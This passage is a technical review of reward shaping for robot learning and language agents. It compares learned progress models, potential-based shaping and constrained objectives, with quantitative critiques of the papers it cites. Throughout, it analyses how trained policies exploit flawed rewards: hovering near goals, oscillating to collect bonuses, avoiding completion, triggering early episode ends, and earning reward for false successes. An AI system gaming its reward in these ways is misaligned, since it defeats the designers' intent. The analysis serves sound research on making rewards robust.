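Many false rewards come from images unfamiliar to the progress model. A designer can block some of them by withholding the reward when the model's confidence is low. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *RARM* with a single successful demonstration and a model that compares short video clips. They trained the model on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without any robot data.

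The program cuts the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and assigns each a progress value from 0 to 1 according to its position. During training, it compares the robot's latest clip with all of them and finds the best match. It accepts the match only if the similarity score reaches that clip's threshold,

δ = m − 0.5,

where m is the highest score the clip gets when the program compares the demonstration with itself. Distinctive clips tend to get high scores and uneventful ones low scores, so each needs its own threshold.

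The robot receives a reward of 1 when an accepted match shows more progress than any earlier one in the episode. Otherwise it receives 0, and the progress estimate doesn't change. The robot therefore gets no extra reward for moving back and forth, and the total can't exceed the number of clips in the demonstration. In simulation, Yang and colleagues add a weighted version of this reward to a success reward of 5 and a penalty of 0.5 per step.

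RARM has no invariance guarantee, because the program never subtracts the progress rewards, even after a failed attempt. Every advance also earns the same reward, whatever its size, so a robot earns 10 before weighting if it matches ten successive clips one by one but only 1 if it jumps straight to the tenth. The penalty for each step changes the task further, since ten extra steps cancel the reward for a success, before discounting.

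On nine simulated tasks, RARM had the best overall success rates among several ways of computing a dense reward. Yang and colleagues combined every dense reward with the success signal but didn't test the success signal alone or a potential built from RARM's own estimate. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of leaving out the later subtraction.

Yang and colleagues compared the rewards from one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one with the threshold, but 1.89 times as much without it. In a separate test on two simulated tasks, removing the threshold reduced success. Making it too strict also reduced success, because the robot then received little progress reward.

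The real trials do include a success-only baseline. Yang and colleagues started with π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, and trained a small policy to choose the noise from which π0 generates its actions. The table gives successes out of 30 test attempts, before training and after 90 training attempts. RoboMeter is another learned progress model.

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | RoboMeter | RARM |
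|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser from a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM's advantage was largest on shirt folding, which has three stages and rarely succeeds by chance. The advantage emerged only later in training; after 30 training attempts, RARM and RoboMeter each had only 4 successes out of 30. An unreliable dense reward can hurt training. On the container task, training with RoboMeter produced far fewer successes than training on success alone.

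The threshold can't block the model's confident errors. For example, if the robot lays the peg across the hole and lets go, the clip may closely resemble the end of the demonstration. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that contact, force and grip stability can be hard to judge from ordinary images and repetitive tasks remain difficult.

### Constraining the task return

A constraint targets the failure of weighted sums directly. The robot may pursue the dense reward only as long as it doesn't give up task return. Chen and colleagues express this as maximising the sum of task reward and bonus, subject to

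J(π) = the highest achievable task return,

where J(π) is the expected task return of policy π. If an algorithm could enforce this exactly, every permitted policy would be optimal for the task, and the bonus would only decide between equally good ones.

Nobody knows the highest achievable return in advance, so their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the reference. The main policy trains on

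(1 + α) × task reward + bonus.

When the main policy's task return falls below the reference policy's, α rises to give success more weight, and it falls when the main policy is ahead. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed weight for each task.

Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had an estimated 0.65 probability of scoring higher than training on the game score alone. A constant curiosity bonus had a probability of 0.49, about chance. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating the fading bonus. When EIPO was used with a second kind of curiosity bonus, its gains were less consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method for other auxiliary rewards, but their experiments don't include learned progress estimates.

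With a sparse success reward, the constraint is weakest at the start, when the robot most needs guidance. If the reference policy has never inserted the peg, its task return is 0. A robot that waits above the hole forever also earns 0, which meets the constraint, so α doesn't rise.

Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), Lee and colleagues' successor to EIPO, uses a different reference. It requires the main policy to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained only on the dense reward. This is a more demanding standard when the robot learns nothing from the success reward alone. HEPO also simplifies training by collecting half of the attempts with each policy and using all of them to update both.

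This constraint sets a minimum task return, which can be far below the best achievable one. Suppose one policy has a task return of 0.9 and a dense return of 5, while another has a task return of 0.4 and a dense return of 9. If the reference policy's task return is 0.4, the constraint allows both, and the second has the higher sum. EIPO's exact constraint would exclude the second policy if 0.9 is the best possible task return.

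Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on simulated robots and pairs of robot hands, using hand-written dense rewards. HEPO outperformed a standard algorithm trained on carefully engineered rewards. With rewards written by non-experts, the standard algorithm often failed, while HEPO could match the performance obtained with expert rewards.

On a real robot, either method would have to compare two success rates estimated from few attempts. If the true rates are 40 and 50 per cent and each policy makes 30 attempts, the measured difference has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the algorithm could easily move α in the wrong direction.

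### Learning the dense reward from outcomes

A progress model trained on other people's videos doesn't learn from the robot's failures unless someone keeps training it. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) instead builds the dense reward from the robot's own successes and failures. If the robot finds a behaviour that earns a high dense reward but fails at the task, the failed attempts become new evidence against it.

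Their reward for taking action a in state s is

R + λ × clip[log(w⁺(s,a) / w⁻(s,a))].

Here w⁺ is the share of successful attempts in which the robot took that action in that state at that time step, and w⁻ is the corresponding share of failed attempts. The logarithm is positive when the behaviour is more common in successes than in failures, and negative when it is less common. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight.

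Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of success, for any positive λ and β and any set of past attempts. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, although the starting state may vary. It also assumes exact counts, a fixed time limit and a final state that the robot can enter only after success. The states and actions must be countable, a condition Tsao and colleagues describe as a convenience.

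The argument works backwards from the time limit. Suppose the robot can no longer succeed in the time left. Then no successful attempt can have passed through its current situation at this time step, so w⁺ is 0 and the dense reward is −λβ, the lowest possible value. The same holds at every remaining step. If success is still possible, a successful path earns at least −λβ per step, plus 1 for success. A policy that maximises total reward therefore never gives up a reachable success.

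The result is narrower than policy invariance in two ways. Every optimal policy under the new reward succeeds whenever possible, but some policies that were optimal under the sparse reward may no longer be optimal. The proof also assumes no discounting, so early and late successes count equally.

The argument fails when outcomes are random, because a success may be luck. Suppose action A succeeds half the time and action B 60 per cent of the time, but the robot has succeeded in both of its attempts with A and in six of ten with B. No failure includes A, so its logarithm reaches the upper limit. With the settings from the LIBERO experiments, λ = 0.05 and β = 20, A receives a bonus of 1, as much as completing the task, while B receives about −0.01. The robot is therefore likely to prefer A, at least until further failures correct the counts.

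Exact counts are impossible with camera images, so the practical version trains a classifier f to distinguish actions in successful attempts from actions in failed ones, and replaces the ratio of counts with f / (1 − f). Tsao and colleagues use one classifier for all time steps and discount future rewards, both of which depart from the proof. If pausing above the hole is twice as common in successes as in failures, each time step spent pausing earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. With γ = 0.99, an endless pause earns about 3.5 in total, more than the reward for inserting the peg. The classifier should learn to lower this reward as attempts that pause until time runs out are added to the failure set.

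In most of the experiments, the method improves policies that already succeed some of the time. On 16 LIBERO kitchen tasks, it learned faster than training on success alone and reached final success rates above 80 per cent in all three kitchens. On three tasks in RoboCasa, another kitchen simulator, it reached about 90 per cent, while none of the other methods improved the policy. With π0 on four LIBERO tasks, it needed about half as many steps as the sparse reward to reach 90 per cent.

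Tsao and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move a toy corn cob into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. The success rate rose above 80 per cent on all three tasks. Training on the success signal alone did not improve performance on the first two. The real world isn't strictly deterministic, so these results show that the method can work where its proof doesn't apply, but they don't extend the guarantee to those settings.

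When new policies were trained from 200 demonstrations, the method only matched an older technique that imitates the demonstrations and ignores the success signal. The suggested reason is that the new policy failed almost every attempt at first, so both classifiers had seen similar examples. In a separate test, replacing some of the failures in the classifier's negative examples with successes slowed learning, so the information about what to avoid was useful.

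The method has little to learn from until the robot succeeds. One of the LIBERO starting policies succeeded 1 per cent of the time, so the program's 20 attempts before training had about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one success. If there are no successes, exact counts give every action the same reward, −λβ.

### Correcting a bonus that is not a potential

Designers can keep a useful bonus and correct its effect on the optimal policy. For example, the correction that Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 subtracts all earlier bonuses at the end of the episode. Their more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, can subtract each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. Spreading out the subtractions avoids one very large penalty on the last step.

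The guarantee holds only if the program subtracts every bonus exactly once and never before the robot receives it. Bahrpeyma groups these corrections with methods that apply only to episodic tasks and to bonuses that don't depend on future actions. The corrections can also remove much of the bonus's practical benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, neither form of subtraction nor the fading weight outperformed the uncorrected curiosity bonus.

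The 2025 paper therefore introduces a correction that subtracts less, called Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS). ADOPS uses separate critic estimates for future task reward and future bonuses, and it changes a bonus only when the bonus would make an inferior action look best or a best action look inferior. Suppose a push succeeds with probability 0.4, so that pushing now is worth 0.4 and waiting one step before pushing is worth 0.396. If there are no other bonuses, ADOPS allows any bonus for waiting below 0.004 and reduces a larger one to just under 0.004.

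With exact values, ADOPS preserves the optimal policies, even for tasks without episodes and for bonuses that depend on future actions. It also allows bonuses that no potential could produce, because the total bonus can depend on the robot's actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed both the uncorrected bonus and the earlier corrections.

In practice, the correction is limited by the critic's accuracy. Before the first success, a critic trained on the sparse reward assigns about 0 to every action, so ADOPS can't identify waiting as the worse choice and has no basis for reducing the bonus for it.

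## Comparisons in simulation

A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so it can give the success reward without error. If a policy still fails, the cause must be the dense term, the learning algorithm or too little training. Simulation is therefore good for testing whether a flawed progress estimate does less harm as a potential than as an ordinary added reward.

### A potential learned from a small model's preferences

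Müller and Kudenko made this comparison in 2026 with VLM-PBRS, their method of fitting a potential to a vision-language model's choices between images. After 10,000 steps of initial exploration, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the robot's experience every 4,000 steps. For each pair, the model describes what the images share and how they differ, then picks the one closer to the goal or declares no preference. With r(s) as the fitted score, the potential is

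Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r(s))),

which is 0.9 times a sigmoid. A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 answers. Both vision-language models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, fit on a single graphics processor.

Müller and Kudenko trained SAC with four rewards. The first was the sparse reward alone, and the second was a hand-written dense reward that used exact object positions. For a fair comparison, the third added the sparse reward to that of RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the fitted score itself as the reward. The fourth was VLM-PBRS. The policy received positions as numbers, so only the reward depended on images.

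The experiments used four tasks from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The table covers five of the seven tasks and compares the two uses of the score with the sparse reward alone. Label accuracy is the share of the preferences the model gave that agreed with the simulator.

| Task | Label accuracy | Score added directly | Score used as a potential |
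|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 0.753 | Helped | Helped |
| Turn on the top burner | 0.702 | Hurt | Helped |
| Flip a light switch | 0.604 | Hurt | Helped |
| Press a button | 0.594 | Hurt | Helped |
| Open a window | 0.547 | Helped | Helped |

Label accuracy didn't predict where direct addition did harm. Direct addition interfered with learning on the burner task, where 70 per cent of the labels were right, but helped on the window task, where 55 per cent were. On the button task, the potential led to the best policy faster than the hand-written reward did. Learning was slower and less reliable in Franka Kitchen than in Meta-World, although Franka Kitchen's labels were more accurate.

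On the other two tasks, opening a door and opening a drawer, the labels were no better than guessing, with accuracies of 0.485 and 0.477. The potential still gave slightly higher returns than the sparse reward.

Each result comes from only five training runs, which is few for this kind of task. Many runs with the sparse reward never found the goal, so the average for that reward depends heavily on chance. Suppose two of five runs succeed with one reward and four of five with another. If the rewards were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 26 per cent of the time. The replay buffers also differed, holding a million steps for the sparse and hand-written rewards and 200,000 for the two learned ones. The pattern across seven tasks is more convincing than the result on any single task.

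### What an accuracy of 0.547 means

Müller and Kudenko measured label accuracy with the same test that revealed Ovis2's preference for the second image, using 100 images per task from expert runs. The correct answer was the image with the object closer to its goal or, if the object was in the same place in both, the image with the gripper closer to the object. A model that always picks the second image scores 0.495, because neither image is better in the 100 comparisons of an image with itself.

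On the window task, Ovis2 nearly always named the second image, doing so in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons. Always naming the second image would have given 4,950 correct answers, and the model gave about 5,470. The net gain of about 520 must come from the 639 times it named the first image. Each of those answers adds one to the total if it is right and subtracts one if it is wrong, so about 580 of them, or 91 per cent, were right.

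This helps explain how a potential built from such poor labels could speed up learning. The program draws pairs at random, so each image appears second about half the time, and the fit largely averages out the preference for the second image. Much of the score then depends on the rarer "first image" answers. By the same calculation, only about a third of Ovis2's "first image" answers were right on the drawer task, so the fit would tend to rank that task's images in the wrong order.

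Expert runs contain few of the strange positions that an untrained robot reaches, so the measured accuracy may not hold for the images that the model labelled during training.

### Deliberately wrong labels

To vary label quality directly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model's labels with labels from the simulator and flipped a chosen share of them at random. They ran this test only on the door task, with 20 training runs per setting. More accurate labels led to good policies sooner, and a clear gain over the sparse reward appeared at an accuracy of 0.6. Below 0.5, the potential tended to guide the robot away from the goal, and these runs usually started out worse than the sparse baseline.

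The learners still came to maximise the sparse reward when every label was wrong (an accuracy of 0) and the potential therefore ranked positions in reverse order. Policy invariance doesn't guarantee this within a fixed training time, but here ordinary exploration found the goal often enough to overcome the misleading potential.

More surprisingly, all the shaped settings eventually outperformed the sparse baseline, including those with mostly wrong labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may improve exploration even when it is misleading. The offset of the potential may be one reason. If the network has learned nothing and scores every image at 0, the potential is 0.45 everywhere, and each step receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045. This small penalty favours untried actions. A run with a constant potential would show how much of the gain comes from this effect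 rather than from the labels.

Random flips are also easier to overcome than a real model's mistakes. If each label has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, enough labels will reveal the correct order. A model that consistently mistakes a gripper beside the handle for a gripper holding it will repeat the error however many labels it gives. Labels with 60 per cent accuracy in this test are therefore probably more useful than labels with the same accuracy from a vision-language model.

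On the four Meta-World tasks, results were worst with five labels per batch and similar with 10, 20 and 40. A loss function designed for noisy labels made no clear difference.

### Episodes that continue after success

In all seven tasks, episodes end only at the time limit, which is 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen. The goal is therefore not a terminal state, and the potential there correctly keeps its normal value. The robot earns a reward of 1 at every step while the object is in its goal position.

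Müller and Kudenko set the potential to 0 at terminal states but do not specify whether the learner treats the time limit as a terminal state or bootstraps through it. Getting this wrong would do little damage. Discounted to the start of an episode, a leftover potential of 0.9 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.006, in Meta-World and about 0.054 in Franka Kitchen. Even at the last step, it is less than the reward for one step at the goal.

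The repeated reward affects the comparison more. The cap of 0.9 on the potential suits a goal reward of 1 given once, but a robot that reaches the goal early and stays there receives a discounted return close to 100. The potential is tiny by comparison, so it can guide the first search, but the success reward soon outweighs it.

Direct addition is also less dangerous here than in the peg example. The fitted score lies between 0 and 1, so a robot receives less than 1 per step outside the goal and at least 1 per step inside it. Suppose the model gives 0.9 both to the goal and to a false position where the robot is hovering. The robot receives 0.9 per step for hovering and 1.9 per step at the goal, so leaving is better if it can reach the goal within about 74 steps, even if it receives nothing on the way. If success instead ended the episode and added 1 only once, the return would be up to 90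 for hovering and less than 2 for success.

Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures of direct addition to wrong labels that created bad incentives. Given these numbers, though, success may still have been the best policy under the reward in many of the failed runs. In those runs, the robot would have settled where the score was high before it discovered the larger reward at the goal. Ending the episode on success would be a stricter test of policy invariance.

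### When direct addition works

Other simulated experiments found that adding a learned reward directly can help, especially when the designer limits its total or rewards change in progress. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, trained a progress model partly on simulated failures, including collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. They then used its score to improve π0 on LIBERO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains on fresh data. After every chunk of five actions, the program added

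score × 5 / maximum episode length

to the sparse reward, so the dense rewards in an episode can't add up to more than 1. The result was as good as or better than training on success alone, with 500 test attempts for each saved policy.

The cap keeps every failure below every success if rewards aren't discounted. It has the same weakness as SRPO's rule, because holding the peg above the hole until time runs out can still earn more on average than a push that might fail. But π0 had already trained on LIBERO demonstrations, so it didn't have to find its first success by following the score, and holding still was not an obvious improvement on what it could already do.

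*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts how far apart two frames are in a successful video, as a fraction of the video's length, with a negative sign if the second frame comes earlier. During training, the reward for each step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it, plus a weighted success signal. On ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert videos for each, the robot reached nearly perfect success on nine within 200,000 steps. TimeRewarder outperformed the benchmark's hand-written dense reward in final success and learning speed.

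Liu and colleagues relate their reward to potential-based shaping, but their formula omits γ, and its separate predictions need not sum to zero around a loop. The reward is therefore not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. But a robot that stands still should earn about 0, which removes the most obvious way to exploit a raw score.

Two direct comparisons support rewarding change. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) takes its score from a policy trained on demonstrations. The score is a rough measure of how typical a robot's behaviour is of those demonstrations. In two simulated tasks, SAC agents trained on the raw score stopped improving early, apparently because they stayed in common situations. A version based on transitions between states performed nearly as well as an ideal dense reward, and adding the sparse reward to that version worked best.

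Yang and colleagues found the same in their nine simulated tasks, where rewarding raw similarity to the demonstration worked less well than RARM's reward for new progress. In a separate test, they pushed the arm off course in the middle of LIBERO episodes. RARM's policies succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time without a push, 90.9 per cent after a 5 cm push and 48.2 per cent after a 20 cm push. The corresponding rates for RoboMeter's policies were 48.8, 40.5 and 23.7 per cent. The 5 cm push lowered RARM's success rate less than RoboMeter's, but the 20 cm push roughly halved both.

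### Milestones for language agents

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models that act in simulated worlds. The agents do household tasks in ALFWorld and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The simulator checks whether the task succeeded, and the only outside reward comes at the end.

For each task, a pretrained model uses the task description and one successful expert run to generate an ordered list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. For example, picking up a cup might be worth 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, a frozen Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters identifies which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential. In a separate test, this model identified the correct milestone 86.7 per cent of the time in ALFWorld and 70 per cent in ScienceWorld.

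Zhao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO trained on outcomes alone. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Agent | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potential | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.90 | 60.50 | 51.56 | 55.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.70 | 72.10 | 66.40 | 74.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.43 | 53.64 | 42.96 | 46.09 |

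The potential helped in all six cases, by 3.13 to 8.33 percentage points. Some gains are small in absolute terms. The ALFWorld test has 134 games, so a 3.4-point gain is between four and five games.

The method is not policy-invariant, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The shaping term uses γ = 0.99, but the program sums the rewards with a discount of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. This mismatch rewards the agent for spending time at high potential. The sum has the same form as generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, but GRPO has no critic that could learn to offset the bias. The program also keeps the last potential when an episode fails, although the terminal potential should be 0.

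A large success reward limits the damage. The success reward is 10, and an episode lasts at most 30 actions. With these settings, waiting at a potential of 0.9 in the peg example would be better than pushing only if the push succeeded less than about 7 per cent of the time. With a success reward of 1, the threshold would be about 39 per cent. But the success reward can't help when all eight attempts at a task fail.

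The methods compared also differ in more than the potential. The new method calculates credit separately for each action and benefits from an expert run that the baseline does not use. Zhao and colleagues kept the factor at 0.95 throughout and did not test 1, which makes the two discounts equal. The experiment therefore shows that the combined changes help, but not how much the milestones contribute or whether proper shaping would have done as well.

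### Extra terms that break the potential form

A reward can start from a potential and lose the guarantee through later additions. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, compute Φ with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors. Their potential is 0.7 times the similarity between the current image and a description of the goal, minus 0.3 times the similarity between the current image and the first image of the episode. Since the first image doesn't change during an episode, this would be an acceptable potential if the critic could also see that image. The full reward is

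base + β × σ(Φ) × (1 + max(0, change in Φ)),

where σ is a sigmoid that rises steeply around a threshold of 0.7. The base is either Φ itself or its plain change.

None of these parts has the potential-based form. Using Φ as the base rewards the robot for staying where it is, and the plain change in Φ lacks the factor γ. The sigmoid term also adds reward at every step, whether or not the robot moves. With the recommended steepness of 10 and β = 0.5, a robot that holds a potential of 0.9 receives about 0.44 per step from this term, or a discounted total of 44 if it waits forever with γ = 0.99. The last factor rewards increases in Φ without penalising decreases, so the robot can collect extra reward by moving back and forth.

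With the CLIP formula, the potential may never get high enough for the sigmoid to matter, in which case the base term would provide almost all the reward. Reaching 0.7 would require a perfect match with the text and no similarity to the first image, and at a potential of 0 the sigmoid is only about 0.0009. *Reward-Zero* also recommends β = 0.5 in its method description but uses 0.1 by default in its experiments, so it is hard to calculate how large the extra reward was.

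A designer who wants stronger guidance near completion can keep the guarantee by defining a new potential Ψ = Φ + βσ(Φ) and adding γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward. The reward still rises steeply near the threshold, but the robot loses that gain if it retreats.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues added their reward to hand-written dense rewards in ManiSkill, another robot simulator, and found that PPO learned faster and more stably. Because the baseline was already dense, the experiment doesn't show whether a sparse success reward could limit the influence of the added reward.

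They also tested the CLIP potential on six short image sequences from successful runs. It rose in 13 of 18 steps towards completion, compared with 12 for the best method based on written captions. It rose at every step in only two of the six sequences. In the peg insertion task, the peg was about seven pixels wide in the image that CLIP received, so the model could hardly detect whether the peg was in the hole.

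### Sparse and dense rewards in Franka Kitchen

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) uses first-person videos to train a model that predicts how points on an object, such as a microwave door, move from one frame to the next when a person does the task. The robot gets a reward when the object moves in the predicted direction. If the gripper misses the handle and pulls back, the door stays still and the robot gets no reward.

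They compared this motion reward with three others in Franka Kitchen: the sparse success reward, a hand-written dense reward and VIP. The learned rewards replaced the success reward. Each method had eight runs, which started from a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and continued training for 300,000 steps. On the cabinet task, the three dense rewards performed about equally well. On the microwave task, the motion reward closely matched the hand-written one and clearly outperformed VIP. A separate comparison on the microwave task included RoboReward, a large model that rates a whole attempt from 1 to 5. It outperformed the sparse reward but did worse than every reward that gave feedback at each step.

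The plotted curves show the best policy found so far, which makes learning look steadier than it was. Each evaluation used 20 episodes. If a policy's true success rate stays at 50 per cent, the best of six evaluations will average about 64 per cent by chance. All the methods benefit from this, but the curves don't show when a run learned the task and then lost the ability to do it.

During development, Verghese and Atkeson found that the robot avoided finishing the task. The reward at every step was between 0 and 1, and success ended the episode, so the robot kept moving the object to collect more reward. They then subtracted 1 from every reward, so a robot that had earned 0.5 per step now lost 0.5 per step and could stop the losses by finishing.

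This repair gives the robot an incentive to finish the task, but an equal incentive to end the episode early in any other way. If a safety stop also ended the episode, the robot would have a reason to trigger it. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of 0 creates no such incentive, and a success reward would distinguish success from a safety stop. The same learned reward would have caused less trouble in Müller and Kudenko's version of Franka Kitchen, where episodes continue after success.

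### What an exact success signal leaves out

With an exact success signal from the simulator, researchers can trace a failure to a particular dense reward. The simulator can also supply perfect or wrong labels on demand. On a real robot, a camera or a person has to recognise success. If a classifier mistakes a peg lying across the hole for an inserted one, the false reward becomes part of R, and potential-based shaping preserves the wrong task. Experiments with an exact signal cannot measure how often this happens. The simulator usually provides the test score as well, so a badly written success rule would raise both the training reward and the score.

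Simulation also makes it practical to run many attempts. At ten commands a second, a real robot would need about 28 hours of continuous movement to complete the million steps in Müller and Kudenko's runs, plus time to reset the scene. Their simulated robot with entirely wrong labels recovered because it could keep exploring. A real robot limited to 100 attempts might stop long before it recovered.

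## Trials on real robots

Tan and colleagues report a large gain from potential-based shaping on real robots in their Robo-Dopamine system, but the same learned model supplies both the potential and the success reward. In a later study, people judged success, and shaping with a learned potential still helped.

### The Robo-Dopamine system

The progress model in Robo-Dopamine was trained on about 3,400 hours of video, made up of more than 100,000 recordings of over 350 everyday tasks. About 61 per cent of the raw samples show real robots, 13 per cent simulated robots and 26 per cent people. Annotators marked the frames where one sub-task ended and the next began. Robo-Dopamine then took the same number of frames from each sub-task and numbered them in order, so every sub-task covers an equal share of the progress scale, however long it lasts. Within each sub-task, the progress labels still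 follow elapsed time.

Tan and colleagues adapt this model to a new task with one human demonstration, but they use 20 to 30 to train the robot's policy. The policy starts from Octo-Small, a pretrained robot policy, and trains with ConRFT, an algorithm that combines imitation with Q-learning. The robot then practises while a person watches and corrects unsafe actions, and the corrected attempts are added to the demonstrations that the policy imitates.

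At each step, the program adds the usual shaping term to a "gold" success reward, which is 1 when Φ(s′) reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise. On the real robots, the shaping term uses γ = 0.98.

### Comparison with a sparse reward

Tan and colleagues compared Robo-Dopamine with sparse-reward training on ten simulated and eight real tasks. The real tasks included inserting a block, completing a circuit, folding a towel and capping a pen. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes each method needed to reach 80 per cent of its own final success rate.

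| Tasks | Reward | Final success | 80 per cent of final | Episodes to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated | Sparse | 79.9% | 63.9% | 560 |
| Ten simulated | Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 64.8% | 395 |
| Eight real | Sparse | 68.0% | 54.4% | 183 |
| Eight real | Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% | 76.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the two methods reached almost the same success rate, and Robo-Dopamine needed 29 per cent fewer episodes. On the real robots, it reached a much higher success rate in fewer episodes (150 against 183), so the episode counts alone understate its advantage. However, 150 is the number of episodes needed for about 76 per cent success, while the paper's abstract gives it as the number needed for 95 per cent.

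The simulated comparison may mix the effect of the reward with the effect of the algorithm. Robo-Dopamine used two combinations of algorithm and starting policy, PPO with OpenVLA-OFT and ReinFlow with π0, while the sparse baseline used PPO. The appendix reports 81 per cent for ReinFlow with π0. If this is the 81.0 in the table, the two methods differed in algorithm and starting policy as well as reward.

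This is less of a problem for the real tasks, where Robo-Dopamine and the baseline both used ConRFT. The main text names Cal-QL for Robo-Dopamine, but the appendix explains that it used ConRFT, which extends Cal-QL. Other differences may remain, because the paper doesn't specify what detected success for the sparse baseline or how often people intervened under each reward.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Robo-Dopamine's progress model in simulation, with the same learner and starting policy for every reward. The simulator determined success. Across 40 LIBERO tasks, using the model as a potential raised average success by about three percentage points over the sparse reward. Success rose by ten points in one group of tasks but did not improve in two others. These results probably understate what the model can do, because Nie and colleagues scored each image only by comparing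 it with the start. In Tan and colleagues' own tests, relying on that comparison alone lowered success from 85.0 to 65.7 per cent.

### The ablation without policy-invariant shaping

Tan and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time on three real tasks. The full system succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time. Success fell to 63.2 per cent without the adaptation to one demonstration. It fell to 41.3 per cent without policy-invariant shaping, and they report that in this case the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stop there.

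Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies what replaced the shaping term, or whether the success reward stayed. The robot tended to stop early, which suggests that some dense reward remained. The most likely candidate is the plain change in progress, because it is the only alternative the paper analyses. These details matter, as the table for the earlier peg example shows.

| Possible reward in the ablation | Pushing beats waiting forever if its chance of success exceeds |
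|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 |
| Success reward plus plain change | 0.45 |
| Plain change only | 0.9 |
| Success reward plus raw score, with a weight of 1 | Never |

If the ablation also removed the success reward, that could explain much of the fall from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent. The result shows that one unspecified alternative worked badly, but not how much the potential-based form contributed.

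The 41.3 per cent also cannot safely be compared with the sparse baseline's 68.0 per cent, because the ablation must have used different training runs or different tests. If the full system's 85.0 per cent on three tasks came from the same training runs and tests as its 95.2 per cent on all eight, its average on the other five would have to be 101 per cent.

### One model for progress and success

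Suppose the robot lays the peg across the hole and the progress model scores the result at 0.96. This triggers the success reward. With the final potential set to 0, the false finish returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, as much as a real insertion. A push that succeeds with probability 0.4 returns −0.5 on average, so the robot should choose the false finish. Policy invariance cannot help, because the error is in the success reward itself. (Tan and colleagues prove invariance for runs that never end and don't mention setting the final potential to 0.)

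A small scoring error matters more at the success threshold than in the potential. If the model scores an image at 0.95 instead of 0.94, the potential changes by 0.01, and the next step subtracts that difference. But if the error moves the score past the threshold, the success reward changes from 0 to 1.

Even a perfect estimate would reach the 0.95 threshold too early. In a task with four sub-tasks, the last one covers the scale from 0.75 to 1, so the score reaches 0.95 when the robot still has a fifth of that sub-task left. If a peg must go all the way in, that last fifth may determine whether the task succeeds.

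Averaging three comparisons gives some protection. Each normally contributes at most 1, so the average can't reach 0.95 if any of them is below 0.85. But all three come from the same network and may share a mistake. The optional check for unfamiliar scenes can also miss a shared mistake. If the comparisons with the start and the goal are wrong in the same way, at 0.95 and 0.97, the check still gives the new score a weight of about 0.99 with the setting used in simulation.

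Tan and colleagues tested how well the model classified recorded attempts. They collected 60 attempts at each of three tasks, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 167 of the 180 correctly, or 92.8 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for GPT-5. However, the test counted an attempt as successful if its final progress exceeded 0.8 and its average progress over the last third exceeded 0.6. It therefore doesn't measure how often the 0.95 rule gives a false reward during training.

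The high success rates of the trained policies are indirect evidence that the rule worked on these tasks. If people judged the final tests, a policy that had learned false finishes would have done badly, but the paper doesn't specify who judged them.

### Robots that judge their own practice

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, also use one model both to compute rewards and to detect success. They train a vision-language model on demonstrations to predict d, the number of steps left until the robot reaches its goal. The reward for a step is d before the step minus d after it. When d is very small, the program treats the task as complete and ends the episode.

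This design gives no separate reward for completing the task. The reward is the plain change in a potential of −d. As the earlier algebra showed, this also rewards the robot for being in high-scoring states. Ghasemipour and colleagues intend this effect because it keeps the robot in situations that the demonstrators handled well.

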